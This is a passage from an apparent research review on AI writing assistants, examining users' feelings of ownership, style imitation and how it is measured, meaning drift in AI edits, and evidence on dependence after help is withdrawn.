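Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, did find a difference in feelings of ownership in a larger experiment, though with apps rather than text. They asked 300 people to name a goal, such as walking more, and for 240 of them a language model built a small app to help. Everybody answered three questions about their interests and motives, but the model received the answers for only half of the 240. Both groups had therefore put in the same effort, unlike those in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Among people who could not revise their app, ownership averaged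 3.49 out of 5 with personalisation and 2.88 without it.

Other participants could request up to three revisions, but this did not raise ownership. Their ownership scores averaged 2.80 with an unpersonalised app and 3.16 with a personalised one. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that people feel ownership when they recognise themselves in something, whether or not they worked on it. They call the result exploratory because it was one of eleven outcomes and they did not correct for multiple comparisons. Each revision rebuilt the whole app and could remove the personal details that made it recognisable, so the experiment may understate the value of revising a text sentence by sentence.

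Personalisation can probably make a product feel more like the user's own, at least when it draws on who the user is. But participants' sense of ownership fell in Qin and colleagues' Singapore experiment, which personalised only the content.

### Why people sign texts they do not feel they own

Draxler and colleagues also had participants post their cards on a blog-style website with an empty text box for the author. For each of the three kinds of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI. Most of the others gave their own names, although people generally felt these texts belonged more to the AI. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect.

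The researchers repeated the test in December 2022 with 96 new people. Each received two finished postcards, one supposedly by an AI and one supposedly by a human ghostwriter named Sasha. GPT-3 had written both without personalisation, but participants had submitted writing samples and believed the ghostwriters had used them. This time the website offered a menu of authors that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha" and the participant's own name. Of the 96 participants, 71 credited the AI and 79 credited the human ghostwriter.

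People may well credit humans more readily, but the gap between 71 and 79 is not the strong evidence for this that Draxler and colleagues take it to be. They report a McNemar's test statistic of 31.92, which cannot be right for these counts. The statistic is the square of the difference (8 × 8 = 64) divided by the number of people who credited one ghostwriter and not the other. That number must be at least 8, so the statistic cannot exceed 8.

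The difference between the two experiments is much larger. At most 23% of participants credited the AI when given an empty box, compared with 74% when given a menu. The experiments differed in other ways, and thinking about Sasha may have made people more conscious of credit. But people expect to put a name in a box marked "author", and may not have considered "AI" a possible answer until they saw it on the menu. Some of those who left the AI out in July were probably just filling in the form as they usually would.

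Participants also gave reasons for not crediting the AI. Many saw it as a tool, and one pointed out that nobody credits Word or Google Docs. Another thought readers would be offended if the sender seemed to have made no effort. Some compared the AI with human ghostwriters, who have long worked without credit. One participant thought it unnecessary to mark AI text, "especially if it reflects who you are", although this person was in the placebo group, whose postcards were not personalised.

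A signature also has a different purpose from an ownership rating. The name on a postcard shows a friend who sent the greeting and vouches for it. A minister who signs a letter written by an adviser takes responsibility for its contents without claiming to have written it. People can therefore honestly sign a text that does not feel like their own, so a signature is weak evidence of how they feel. In the second experiment, the correlation between participants' ownership ratings and whether they credited the AI was only 0.24.

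*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) recommends measuring ownership and claimed authorship separately. It cites research by Wasi and colleagues, who found that people were willing to claim authorship of content they did not feel they owned, and felt less ownership of AI-generated poems than of emails.

Even the ownership scores do not all measure the same thing. Draxler and colleagues asked participants who the text *should* belong to, which is partly a question about fairness, and their scale meant that giving more ownership to the AI left less for the participant. Zhang and colleagues averaged the answers to four questions, which covered responsibility and connection as well as ownership. Someone who takes full responsibility for a letter to the tax office but feels no connection with it could score 4 out of 7, the same as someone who gives middling answers to all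 four questions. Neither measure covers whether the person could have changed the text.

### Whether effort restores ownership

If people feel that a text is their own because they controlled it, they should feel this more strongly when they give the AI more detailed directions. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, tested this with stories of 150 to 200 words. Participants wrote one story alone, and for the others they wrote a prompt of a fixed length from which GPT-3.5 generated the story. The two experiments had 31 and 34 participants, and both used the same four kinds of question as Zhang and colleagues.

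| What the participant wrote | Ownership (1–7), first experiment | Ownership (1–7), second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | – |
| Prompt of 50–100 words | 3.90 | – |
| Prompt of 150–200 words | 4.57 | 4.69 |
| Prompt of 175–200 words | – | 4.70 |
| Prompt of 200–250 words | – | 4.54 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | 6.19 |

Going from a three-word prompt to one of at least 50 words raised ownership by 2.1 points, about five times the effect of personalisation in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The tasks were different and a three-word prompt is an extreme case, but the comparison suggests that a user's own contribution matters more than whether the assistant is personalised to their style. Ownership then levelled off as prompts got longer. People who wrote prompts of at least 200 words to get a story of no more than 200 still felt about 1.6 points less ownership than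 when they wrote alone.

These results don't show whether effort or control was responsible. Most of the longer prompts contained plot details, and 25 of the 62 in the first experiment contained only plot details. A longer prompt therefore took more thought and also brought the story closer to what the participant had in mind.

In a follow-up, *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2025) made short prompts tedious to submit. Unless they wrote 150 words, the 29 participants had to hold down the button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Median ownership, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 28 with a normal button, 41 with the delay and 47.5 with the slider. Median prompt length also rose, from 15 words with the normal button to 35 with the delay and 49 with the slider. But ownership was more closely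 related to how mentally demanding people found the task (a correlation of 0.50) than to the length of the prompt (0.28). Describing the slider, one participant reported "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it".

Moving a slider does not change a story, so if it makes the story feel more personal, effort can increase feelings of ownership without giving the user any control. The experiment is only suggestive, because people always used the normal button first and may have become more enthusiastic about the task over time. In a second experiment, 30 other people used the same devices while an AI suggested questions to think about, such as how the characters' relationship affects the plot. Their prompts grew to about 150 words, but they did not feel significantly more ownership than the people who had received no suggestions. The groups were small and made up of different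 people, so the comparison could have missed a moderate gain.

Personalisation may strengthen people's feeling that a text is their own by making it sound like them. It may also weaken that feeling, because an assistant that already knows a user's habits can work from a three-word request, which removes much of the effort that produces it.

### Why ownership is weak evidence of control

In the psychological theory behind these studies, as Ahmed and colleagues summarise it, people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, knowing it intimately, or investing themselves in it. Because control is only one of these possible causes, a feeling of ownership is not reliable evidence of control. Reza and colleagues likewise distinguish agency, which concerns the process of writing, from ownership, which concerns the finished text.

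Control and ownership also differed in the postcard experiments. Participants felt more in control when they edited a draft than when they chose or received one, but they did not feel measurably more ownership. After allowing for how participants had produced the text, a ten-point move towards "me" on the control scale went with a move of only about two points on the ownership scale. In the second experiment, people felt slightly more ownership of a postcard when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought Sasha had, although they had shaped neither text and felt equally in control of both. The only difference was who they thought had helped them. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) similarly concludes from earlier research that ownership depends on how writers see the AI as a partner as well as on how much it wrote.

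Personalisation makes a feeling of ownership an even weaker sign that the user controlled the text. Suppose that half of all users steer their drafts closely and half do not. With generic suggestions, 80% of those who steer feel ownership and 20% of the others do, so 80% of the people who feel ownership steered their drafts. Now suppose that style imitation raises the two figures to 85% and 60%. More people feel ownership, but only 59% of them steered. The numbers are invented, but ownership becomes a weaker sign of control whenever familiar wording appeals most to people who would otherwise have felt that the text was not theirs.

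A user's feeling that a text is their own can mislead an observer. For example, Ana's assistant drafts an email that turns Tom down but ends "Next time for sure!" She glances at it and sends it five seconds later because it feels entirely hers. She meant to turn him down but not to promise a next time, and she can't tell from her feeling of ownership which part she chose.

People may also be unable to tell later which ideas and words were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people think of solutions to problems and write a sentence about each, using a chatbot for the idea, the sentence, both or neither. About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and said where the idea and the wording had come from. They identified the source of the idea correctly 92% of the time when they had done everything themselves, but only 38% of the time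 when the chatbot had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence. In the second case, they usually took the chatbot's idea for their own. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

The chatbot did not imitate anyone's style. Zindulka and colleagues explain that when people cannot clearly remember where a text came from, they rely on cues such as how fluently it reads. Imitation could make remembering harder by removing differences in wording that might have reminded Ana of the source, though the researchers did not test that in this experiment.

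Tom is the opposite case. He has to send a sponsor a formal report on his event. He tells the assistant which points to make and in what order, rejects two drafts, corrects the attendance figures and has it remove a paragraph that flatters the sponsor. The report says exactly what he wants, but he finds the prose dreary and feels no attachment to it. Tom had far more control than Ana, but a study that measured only ownership would conclude that the assistant had taken over his writing and not hers.

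There are probably real people like Tom. Among those who revised their apps in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, the average rating for sense of ownership was 3.49 after one revision, 3.08 after two and 2.57 after three, while their sense of agency stayed about the same. The most likely explanation is that people kept revising because they disliked what they had. Zindulka and colleagues also found that when participants had supplied an idea and the chatbot had written it up, they failed to recognise the idea as their own 36% of the time.

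A better questionnaire would ask about control directly, but it would measure only perceived control. Establishing effective control requires testing the assistant itself. Draxler and colleagues asked participants whether the AI had felt like a tool they could control. When participants simply received a postcard and could not change a word, their typical answer was still 4 out of 7, the midpoint of the scale.

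### Whether the feeling matters in itself

A defender of personalisation could give up the claim about control and still argue that ownership is worth protecting. Someone who sends a letter of condolence wants to mean it, and that is harder if the words seem to be somebody else's. On this view, it hardly matters who produced the words, as long as the sender recognises them as what they wanted to say. Ahmed and colleagues offer some theoretical support by drawing on self-determination theory, an account of motivation which holds that people make a goal their own by recognising its value, regardless of how much work they put into it. This kind of recognition can also be part of autonomy, if the person has read the text properly and would endorse it on reflection.

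Feeling ownership of a text also matters for practical reasons. Joshi and Vogel cite research on human co-authors suggesting that losing too much ownership could discourage people from writing together again. Ownership can also make people feel more responsible, which is useful if they are to check what an assistant has written.

But people will sometimes accept a weaker sense of ownership in exchange for help. Joshi and Vogel describe an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants felt less ownership when the AI was the main writer, yet were willing to give up some of their pay to have its help. Few users would want to pump a slider 200 times before each email to feel that it was more their own. For a routine message like Tom's report, losing that feeling may not matter to the writer.

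It also matters whether the feeling is based on something true. Suppose a company falsely tells Ana that its assistant has learned from her emails, and her drafts feel more like hers as a result. She would probably be annoyed to find out, even though the lie strengthened the feeling, because she wanted the emails to sound like her and had taken the feeling as a sign that they did.

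## Whether AI help changes a user's style and ideas

Ana's feeling that an email sounds like her is weak evidence that it does. Researchers can check more directly by comparing what people write with an assistant to what they write alone. Some have compared the style of the texts, and others the topics and opinions in them. Most of the assistants they studied did not imitate anyone's writing, so the results are only indirect evidence about personalised assistants.

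### How a program scores style

LUAR, the network behind Sawant's scores of style similarity, turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers trained it until texts by the same person produced similar lists and texts by different people produced dissimilar ones. To compare texts a and b, a program calculates the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

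Here |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) would score 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6. Some researchers instead report the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity.

A score means little without baselines. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) calculated theirs from product reviews by 2,144 Amazon users. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups, so Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if it was closer than that to the person's real reviews. Baselines also depend on how much text the program receives. In the data Sawant used, different bloggers scored 0.398 when the program compared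 single posts and 0.626 when it combined five posts by each blogger.

Authors tend to return to the same subjects, so a model meant to score style can end up scoring subject matter instead. For *Catch Me If You Can?*, researchers had several models write articles from neutral summaries of journalists' articles, without showing them any of the journalists' writing. A separate program then ranked 50 journalists by how likely each was to be the author. It ranked the journalist who wrote the original article in the top five 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance.

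The same problem affects that study's main finding, that models imitate people's emails much better than their blogs. A program that tests whether two texts share an author accepted about 96% of the imitated emails and 19% of the imitated blog posts. But it also accepted about 85% of emails and 8% to 10% of blog posts from models that were given no samples of the author's writing. The samples therefore added about 11 percentage points for emails and 7 to 11 for blogs. Emails had little room for improvement, which may hide a larger effect, but most of the gap between the genres was present without any samples.

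Measures of style can also give almost unrelated results. Sawant scored 1,000 generated texts by LUAR, by a judging model that looked for five traits of the author's style, and by the frequency of common words such as "the". No two measures had a correlation above 0.07. The judging model found 54% of the traits in texts written from a style profile but only 43% in the authors' own posts, although an imitation can't be closer to an author's style than the author's real writing. Sawant's explanation is that a language model had written both the profile and the judge's list of traits, so the judge was mostly checking whether the writing model had followed instructions. Zhang and colleagues' editor also works from a list of traits, so a good score from this kind of judge would be weak evidence that the editor captures anyone's style.

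A low LUAR score is also ambiguous, since the text could sound like another person or just like a machine. Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, a shorter paper on the same data, argues that LUAR does more than detect machines, because it can distinguish between generated texts that imitate different people. LUAR can do this, but machine origin could still explain most of the low score.

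One way to remove the effect of the texts being machine-made is to compare them with both their intended author and other authors, since that effect should be the same in both comparisons. The generated texts had an average similarity of 0.497 to the intended author and 0.459 to others, a difference of 0.038. For real posts, the difference in similarity between the same author and other authors is 0.130. By this rough measure, the generated texts reproduced a little under a third of what distinguishes one blogger from another. Including texts with no personalisation in the average lowers this estimate, while shared topics may raise it.

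### How well recent models imitate ordinary writers

Gupta and Ishihara tested six models that were available in January 2026. They selected the 100 Amazon reviewers with the most consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one person, and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. They used two prompts, a short one and one that added guidance on style and a strict ban on copying. Each model wrote 200 reviews with each prompt.

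| Model | Successful imitations, both prompts | Sentences copied exactly, short prompt | Sentences copied exactly, despite the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 34 | 47 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0% | 2 | 3 |

Gemini led largely because it copied, often changing only the end of a sentence. For example, it changed one reviewer's "before I had bought the Proctor-Silex" to "before I had bought the off-brand torture device".

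Some repetition is part of a person's style. The reviewers repeated 58 sentences between one half of their samples and the other. Every model except Gemini copied fewer. The other models may have seemed unlike the reviewers partly because they used people's favourite phrases too little. Ana would probably be happy for an assistant to reuse "can't do Thursday, sorry!", but less happy if it reused a sentence that was no longer true. One copied sentence was "I shop on Amazon for everything and think they are great", which the reviewer may no longer believe. Both kinds of copying raise a similarity score.

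The test was also lenient, because the selected reviewers' own reviews were only 0.131 apart on average and an imitation could pass at twice that distance. Even within this group, Gupta and Ishihara found that people with more consistent styles were easier to imitate, whereas having an unusual style made no reliable difference. Someone who writes one way to clients and another way to friends would probably be harder still. However, the models were only prompted, not trained on the person's writing, and their developers have since released newer ones. The success rates therefore date from early 2026 and may be too low for current assistants.

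Each model also kept a recognisable style while imitating others. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs correctly identified whether a review came from a human or from a particular one of the six models 87% of the time. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" were among the most useful clues. Several appear twice in the list, probably because the classifier treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If so, it relied partly on typography that few readers would notice.

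Giving an assistant more samples of a user's writing may not help it imitate their style much. *Catch Me If You Can?* tested models from 2024 and 2025 and found little difference between two samples and ten. Choosing samples on the same topic as the request made the imitation worse. For emails, the share of generated texts for which the right author ranked in the top five fell from 69% to 36%. Patel and colleagues got better results from relevant samples than from random ones, but they compared the output with what the user had actually written, which measures content as well as style. An assistant that looks up Ana's most relevant emails may therefore get her facts right without matching her style.

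### What remains after editing

Users can also edit a draft to make it sound like them. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* tested how well this works, and the researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance. The drafts were not personalised: OpenAI's o4-mini wrote them from only the type of text and some details that the participant wanted to include. The researchers checked and found no evidence that the model had picked up anyone's style from those details.

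The 81 participants chose six kinds of writing from a list of eight that included wedding vows and apology letters. They wrote two alone. For each of the other four, they received a draft of about 150 words and spent at least two minutes making it sound like themselves. The researchers measured similarity with LUAR and reported differences as Hedges' g, the number of standard deviations between two averages, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large.

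| Comparison | Difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the writer's unassisted texts, after editing compared with before | 0.55 |
| Similarity to AI text, after editing compared with before | −0.41 |
| Edited text's similarity to the writer's unassisted texts, compared with its similarity to AI text | −1.43 |
| How well the writer felt the text represented their style, edited compared with unassisted | 0.01 |

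Participants' edits moved the drafts towards their own style more than towards other participants' styles, so they were doing more than making the text sound generally human. One person replaced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man". Others changed "cozy" to "comfortable", switched to British spelling or added religious language. Some added clichés, presumably because they sounded right to them. But the edited texts were still much closer to AI text than to the participants' unassisted writing. Each person's edited texts were also closer to other people's edited texts than to that person's own unassisted writing (g = 1.14).

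The figure of −1.43 probably exaggerates the gap. The comparison texts covered other tasks, so a participant's edited vows might be compared with an apology they wrote. The comparison texts could also be as short as 150 characters, and shorter texts tend to have lower similarity scores. The researchers acknowledge that two comparison texts may not have captured everything about a participant's style. The similarity between a participant's two unassisted texts would be a useful benchmark, because an edited draft could hardly be expected to match their writing more closely than that.

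Participants felt that the edited texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written alone. A large difference is unlikely, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 0.19. Participants' ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). They may have missed the remaining traces of AI style, or noticed them and not cared, or LUAR may measure things that do not matter to people's sense of their own style. The reason matters for autonomy, because writers have lost some control over their text if they missed phrases they would have removed, but not if they thought the phrases were fine.

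For future writing of this kind, 58 participants preferred to edit AI drafts, 20 preferred to write alone and 3 would use the drafts unedited. Those who preferred to write alone attached more importance than the others to the drafts' lack of originality, but not to the drafts' style, so better imitation of a user's style might do little to change their preference.

A draft that imitates the user's style would start closer to how they write and need fewer edits. But people tend to stop editing once a text feels right, and in this experiment texts felt right while some AI style remained. If imitation makes a draft feel right sooner, users may skip edits that would have brought it closer to their own style. An experiment could measure the net effect by giving some people drafts that imitate their style and others generic drafts, then comparing the edited texts.

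### When the meaning changes too

A text can sound like its author and still misstate what the author thinks. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and 55 to write with access to a GPT-4o-mini chat, which they could use as they liked. In the group with access, 28 people had it generate less than 40% of their essay or none of it, and the other 27 relied on it heavily.

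The heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice than the group without AI felt theirs were, but both groups were about equally satisfied with the result. A judging model also rated the heavy users' essays as neutral on the question 68.9% more often than those of the group without AI, a relative increase like going from 30% to 51%.

Access to the AI was random, but participants chose how much to use it. People without a strong opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let the AI write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, although the groups may be too small to show an effect concentrated in half of one group. Differences in who chose to use the AI are less likely to explain the loss of voice, because people rarely complain that an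 essay they wrote themselves is not in their voice.

Abdulhai and colleagues avoided self-selection in a second analysis, which used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had written a draft, received comments from an expert and revised it. The team gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and compared the results with the students' revisions. They measured changes in meaning with a model that converts text into numbers representing its content rather than its style. The students' revisions made small changes in varied directions. The AI revisions made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and many moved towards support for self-driving cars. When the team asked for a general revision, the models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, replacing personal argument with a more formal style.

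Users who ask only for grammar corrections, and supply nothing else, probably keep much more of their meaning than users who ask for a rewrite. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the meaning shifted even when they asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections, but their "minimal" prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which allows the model to change every sentence. On the paper's scale, GPT-5-mini and Gemini moved the meaning by 0.24 to 0.35 with that prompt, but only by about 0.04 to 0.05 with the grammar prompt. On a second scale, the shift for grammar edits about tripled when the models also received the expert's comments, which dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording.

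Small average shifts can still hide serious errors. One student argued that the United States might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When Claude Haiku edited the essay for grammar, it changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the reason and no longer supports the conclusion. Imitating the student's style might have restored their pronouns and plain vocabulary, but it would not by itself have corrected the argument.

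Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that had one review by a human and one that a detector classed as AI-written. The AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility, while the human ones were 58% more likely to criticise a lack of clarity. The average score was 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones, a gap of 0.3 rather than the "full point" reported in the paper's abstract. The differences suggest that reviewers left the choice of criteria to the AI, but those who used it might have chosen similar criteria without it.

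### Ideas that outlast the suggestion

An assistant can also influence sentences that the user types without help. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reactive Writers*, using records of 1,291 people who had written a short statement on whether social media is good for society. Of these, 462 had no AI, 423 had an assistant that favoured social media and 406 had one that criticised it. Both assistants ran on GPT-3 and showed a continuation at the cursor when the writer paused for about two seconds. They were deliberately one-sided and were not personalised.

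Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average. Bhat and colleagues sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics to see whether the assistant also influenced what people wrote about. The odds that a topic appeared in an essay were 3.97 times as high if the writer had seen at least one suggestion on it, and still 1.65 times as high when only words the writer had typed were counted. For a topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays, that means an increase to about 50% and 29% respectively. Each additional suggestion on a topic was associated with 4.4 more words about it, about 2 of them typed by the writer. A reliance score would count nearly half of those extra words as entirely the writer's own.

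These figures probably overstate the influence, because suggestions depend on what the person has already written. Someone who begins by writing about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues accept that their work is not strictly causal. Comparing the groups given different assistants is more reliable, because people did not choose their assistant. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and keeping in touch with friends. The assistants therefore changed the topics of the finished essays, although this comparison does not separate what people typed from the suggestions they accepted.

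The team also had 19 other people write with one of the assistants and then talk through a replay of the session. Many said they read each suggestion and asked themselves whether they agreed with it, instead of asking what they themselves thought. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another disliked the suggestions and argued against them, which still meant writing about topics the assistant had raised.

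Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or change any suggestion. However, they had no say in which ideas the assistant offered, and most did not think about the ones it left out. According to Bhat and colleagues, earlier research with the same data found that one-sided suggestions also shifted the opinions people reported after writing.

After accepting a suggestion, people often reworded it or added an example from their own lives. "It's the same ideas, but just written differently," one participant said. A style-imitating assistant would do the rewording for them, so they would have one less occasion to correct the idea itself. Some participants did make such corrections. One deleted "overall" from the claim that social media is good for society because they were not sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The experiment did not test whether people would make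 fewer corrections to suggestions in their own style. Ordinary assistants also push less hard in one direction, so they probably influence topics less.

### When an assistant learns from its own output

Gmail's drafting feature matches the tone of a user's earlier emails, some of which may contain text the feature wrote. Unless Google filters out that text, the feature will partly imitate its own writing. A simple model illustrates how much this could matter, using invented numbers that do not describe any particular product.

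Suppose that a share r of each finished text comes from the assistant and the user writes the rest. The assistant's output mixes the user's style profile with a share k of the model's default style. After each round of writing, the assistant relearns the profile from the finished texts. If sₙ is the share of default style in the texts from round n, then the assistant's output in the next round contains a share k + (1 − k)sₙ. The user's own part contains none, so:

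sₙ₊₁ = r[k + (1 − k)sₙ]

The first profile comes entirely from the user's own writing, so s₀ = 0 and the first round gives s₁ = rk. The share then rises until it stops changing. Setting sₙ₊₁ and sₙ to the same value, s, gives the long-run share:

s = rk ÷ (1 − r + rk)

With k = 0.2, the results are:

| Round | Default style when r = 0.3 | Default style when r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 18% |
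| 2 | 7% | 31% |
| 5 | 8% | 52% |
| 10 | 8% | 62% |
| Long run | 8% | 64% |

The relearning would hardly affect people who take about a third of their text from the assistant, as in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and Bhat and colleagues. At r = 0.9, close to the 92% that Qin and colleagues measured with personalised content, the default style grows from less than a fifth of the text to almost two thirds.

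Better imitation lowers the long-run share of the default style, but it also makes the first round a less reliable indicator of that share. If k were 0.7 and r were 0.9, the default style would make up 63% of the text in the first round and 86% in the long run, and a user would notice it immediately. If k were 0.2, the first texts would sound mostly right, and the gradual change that followed would be easier to miss.

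The model assumes that r and k stay constant, that styles mix in simple proportions and that users do not edit the assistant's text. Editing would reduce the drift, as the experiment with vows and apologies suggests. The model also assumes that the assistant discards old samples. If half of the samples always came from unassisted writing, the long-run share at r = 0.9 and k = 0.2 would be about 28% instead of 64%. Keeping some of the user's original writing in the profile could therefore prevent most of the drift.

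The most important assumption is that the user's own style stays fixed. If users gradually came to write like their finished texts, and nothing returned them to their old style, the default style would eventually reach 100% for any r and k above zero. A small r or k would only slow this change. The limits of 8% and 64% exist because the user in the model keeps adding writing in the original style.

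To test the model, researchers would need to record which words came from the assistant and, every few weeks, collect samples that the same people wrote without it. They could randomly assign some users to an assistant that relearns their style and others to one with a frozen profile. If the model is right, finished texts should drift further towards the default style with relearning, mainly among heavy users. The unassisted samples would show whether the users' own style had changed, and comparison groups given generic suggestions or no AI would show whether imitation was responsible. The researchers would first have to calibrate LUAR scores on texts with known mixtures of human and AI writing, because the scores do not directly measure how much of a text is in each style.

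Existing data may allow a limited test of whether an AI's style carries over into a user's unassisted writing. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* randomised whether participants wrote alone before or after editing four AI drafts, and published the texts. If the unassisted texts written after editing are closer to AI text than those written before, some of the AI's style carried over, at least for a few minutes. Because the drafts were generic, this would not show what happens after someone uses an assistant that imitates them.

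## Dependence when help continues or is withdrawn

In Qin and colleagues' Singapore experiment, writers with personalised suggestions handed in essays that were 92% AI text. They may still have been able to write an essay alone. Dependence only becomes visible when the help stops, and nobody asked them to repeat the task without the assistant.

### What a test of dependence needs

A drop in quality when the help stops proves little by itself. If an assistant improves Ana's emails, they will get worse when she loses it, even if her own writing is exactly as good as it was before. To find out whether the assistant has changed what she can do, researchers would need an experiment lasting months:

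1. Everyone writes several texts alone.
2. The researchers give a random half of the group an assistant for everyday use, while the others carry on without one.
3. They withdraw the assistant, and everyone writes alone again, once immediately and once some weeks later.
4. Graders who do not know who had the assistant mark all the texts.

The assistant's effect on unassisted writing is then the change in the group that used it minus the change in the group that did not. With invented marks out of 100:

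| | Before | After, without AI | Change | Effect of the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 66 | +6 | – |
| Assistant, outcome A | 60 | 62 | +2 | −4 |
| Assistant, outcome B | 60 | 54 | −6 | −12 |

People who use an assistant may write better than they used to but have missed some practice, or they may have lost a skill. A study cannot distinguish these outcomes unless it measures people's writing before they start using the assistant. Without a comparison group, it would count the first outcome as a success for the assistant.

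The later test matters because someone who is only out of practice may recover within days. Researchers should also ask people whether they feel able to write alone. They should track who drops out, because people who have come to need the assistant have the most reason to skip the session without it. To test personalisation, they would also need a group that uses a generic assistant. No study described below meets all these conditions, and only the communication aid described last had learned to write like its user.

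### Essays after the chatbot has gone

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a four-month study by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), 54 people wrote essays in three sessions. Each time, 18 used a chatbot, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Only 18 of the 54 took part in a fourth session, where those who had used the chatbot wrote without it and those who had used no tools were given it.

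Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps and calculated how closely the signals from different places were linked. The links were weakest in the chatbot group. They were also weaker when former chatbot users wrote unaided, which the researchers interpret as "under-engagement". Chatbot users felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. The researchers call this an accumulation of "cognitive debt" in the paper's subtitle.

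The fourth session cannot show that a debt had built up. The chatbot group had used the chatbot from the first session, so there were no earlier unassisted essays to compare with. There was also no comparison group, because everyone who had been writing without tools now had the chatbot. The no-tools group's earlier essays are a poor substitute, since those writers had practised working alone, unlike the former chatbot users.

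Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, add that participants had seen the fourth session's essay prompts before, and this familiarity could have changed their brain activity. They also found that the original paper contradicts itself about memory. In its results section, former chatbot users quoted more accurately in the fourth session than people who had just received the chatbot, but in its discussion they quoted less accurately. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The more usual target of 80% would require fewer participants, but still well over 18.

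People remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted in, so difficulty quoting an essay is weak evidence that someone couldn't compose another. Kosmyna told Scientific American, for *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad. Her team's *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* asks journalists not to write that language models make people "dumb".

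A larger experiment found that students did slightly better after losing access to AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI and were given ordinary ChatGPT accounts. About a week later, 205 of the 211 students came back, took a test and wrote another essay on the same subject without help.

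Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher on the later test, and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. Neither result is conclusive, because if AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in 15 for the test and one in 12 for the essays. The essay grades also don't measure writing skill alone, since someone who understands carbon capture will write more clearly about it. But the experiment had a proper comparison group and very few dropouts, and it showed no sign that one session with a chatbot left students worse at writing.

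Ratings fell sharply for one group, the students who had ChatGPT do the work for them. Their first essays were rated 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but their essays a week later were rated 0.14 standard deviations below. Nearly all of this fall is the loss of the AI's contribution, which left them about level with the other students, so it is not strong evidence of dependence. The group was also tiny, at 9% of the students who used AI, which must be about seven people.

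### Practice that people miss

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that AI help reduced persistence and unaided performance within minutes, though in arithmetic rather than writing. Participants solved a series of fraction problems, some of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so it was tailored to the task, not the person. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

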